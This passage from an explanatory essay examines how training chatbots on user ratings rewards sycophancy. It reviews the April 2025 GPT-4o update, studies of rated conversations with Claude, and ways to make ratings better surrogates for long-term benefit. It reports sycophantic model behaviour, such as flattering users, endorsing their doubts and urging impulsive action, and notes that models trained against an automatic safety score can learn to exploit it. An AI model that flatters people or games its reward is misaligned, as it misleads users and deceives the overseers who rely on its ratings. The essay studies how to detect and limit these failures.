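Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait added to the trained versions' ratings: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are associations, so the split is uncertain, but it suggests that the training made replies more useful as well as more flattering. A developer who looked only at the average rating could not tell how much of the gain came from usefulness and how much from flattery.

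Replacing people with simulated users would not avoid the problem. When GPT-4o simulated each participant, it rewarded sycophancy about as much as real people did. Even when it read the participant's conversations, it picked the participant's favourite chatbot only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

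The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs reward probably made the shift worse. But OpenAI made several changes at once and published no separate test of each, so it is unknown how much the thumbs reward contributed.

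Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test appeared to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. With only those impressions as a reason to hold back the update, OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

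OpenAI then said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. Its first account promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in collecting and using feedback. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with flattery that misleads them without ever making them dissatisfied.

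In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for ones that could distort users' beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when the conversation showed that a user had already acted on Claude's words in a way that was not true to their own values, for example by sending a message it had written. These users often regretted what they had done. But the share was above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it.

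This does not prove that the risky behaviour caused the high ratings, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Reward models also do not necessarily show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and this did not change the share of risky replies much.

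### What only ratings can provide

Ratings are still worth collecting. A benchmark can test whether a recipe is safe to eat, but only the person who asked for it knows whether it suits their budget, kitchen and guests. Benchmarks also failed to catch the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong before the release, and user feedback helped reveal the fault within days of it.

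People also reward more than charm. In the model fitted to Arena votes, accuracy mattered more than any feature of style, and in PRISM-X, specificity had the strongest association with ratings among the four traits measured. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who ignored ratings would avoid their bias but lose this information. Developers need to know when a rating given today is a safe guide to how well the person will be served in the long run.

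### When a short-term rating can stand in for a long-term outcome

Medical researchers face a similar question when they use blood pressure to judge a drug that is supposed to prevent strokes. They call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint. A rating is a valid surrogate if, once one knows the rating, knowing which version of the system the person used says nothing more about the long-term outcome:

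expected outcome given rating and version = expected outcome given rating

The relationship between rating and outcome must also be the same in the data where the developer measured it and in the decision they use it for.

A correlation between ratings and outcomes is not enough, because a change to the system can affect the outcome without going through the rating. Suppose that each extra point of rating brings 0.5 points of benefit three months later. Then

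change in benefit = 0.5 × change in rating + effect that bypasses the rating

Suppose one update makes answers more specific, another makes them more flattering, and each raises the average rating by 4 points. Based on the ratings, we would predict a benefit of 2 points from each update. That prediction is right for the first update if specificity has no other effect. But if flattery also leads people into bad decisions that reduce the benefit by 3 points, the second update leaves them 1 point worse off. The rating is then a valid surrogate for the benefit of the first update but not of the second.

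To choose the better of two versions, a developer only needs the bypassing effect not to reverse their order. Estimating the size of the benefit requires the full condition, which can also fail over time. In the friendliness experiment, much of the friendly chatbots' early appeal faded within four weeks.

The developer can check the condition using past A/B tests that assigned versions at random. For each test, they plot the change in first-week ratings against the change in the long-term outcome. If the rating is a good surrogate, the points lie close to a line through zero, and a version far below the line has a harmful effect that its rating did not reflect. The check covers only the kinds of change tested, so a dozen layout tests provide little evidence about a new reward for thumbs-ups. The check also depends on choosing the right outcome. Continued use would be a poor choice for detecting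 flattery, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments flattery made people more willing to return.

### Collecting ratings that are harder to mislead

The simplest improvement is to ask raters separately whether an answer was correct, complete and pleasant, as the friendliness experiment did with engagement and helpfulness. On MOOVE, clinicians agreed less with one another about accuracy than about harmlessness, so accuracy may need more raters per answer. The wording of the questions also matters, at least when an AI judge does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than it did when the judges' instructions played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random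 moved the results in both directions.

Raters also need enough information to notice mistakes. To judge factual answers, they need time, reference material, permission to look things up, and enough background to use what they find. To judge advice about a conflict, they might need to hear both sides. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from a broader population and rebalancing the data so that responses get no extra reward for agreeing with a user who needed correcting. Community Alignment shows an encouragingly small preference for agreement, but its prompts and models also differed from those in the other datasets, so its choice of raters may not be the reason.

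Some faults appear only after people act on an answer. A developer can ask a programmer to rate the answer again after running the code, or ask someone a week later how the recipient reacted to a difficult message they had help writing. The people who reply may not be typical, so it is better to contact a random sample repeatedly than to rely on volunteers. Follow-up questions will still miss errors that users never discover. Only an independent check of the answers can find those.

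Finally, a developer can treat accuracy and safety as limits instead of adding them to the rating. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in ratings can outweigh a loss of safety. With a limit, the developer rules out every version that fails too often, then picks the highest-rated one that remains. A hospital that limited failures on harmlessness and accuracy to 8% each would have rejected GPT-OSS-120B and chosen Gemini 2.5 Flash from the models in the MOOVE data. The two models' preference scores differ by only 0.09 logits, so clinicians would be expected to prefer Gemini's answer 48% of the time. Harmlessness failures would drop from 18.0% to 7.2%, and accuracy failures from 18.4% to 5.1%, assuming that the differences would hold if both models answered the same questions.

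Enforcing a limit on the failure rate requires enough data. If 7% of 500 independently checked answers fail, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 5% to 9%, so a version that appears to meet an 8% limit may not. A model trained against an automatic safety score can also learn to exploit that score, so people should do the final check.
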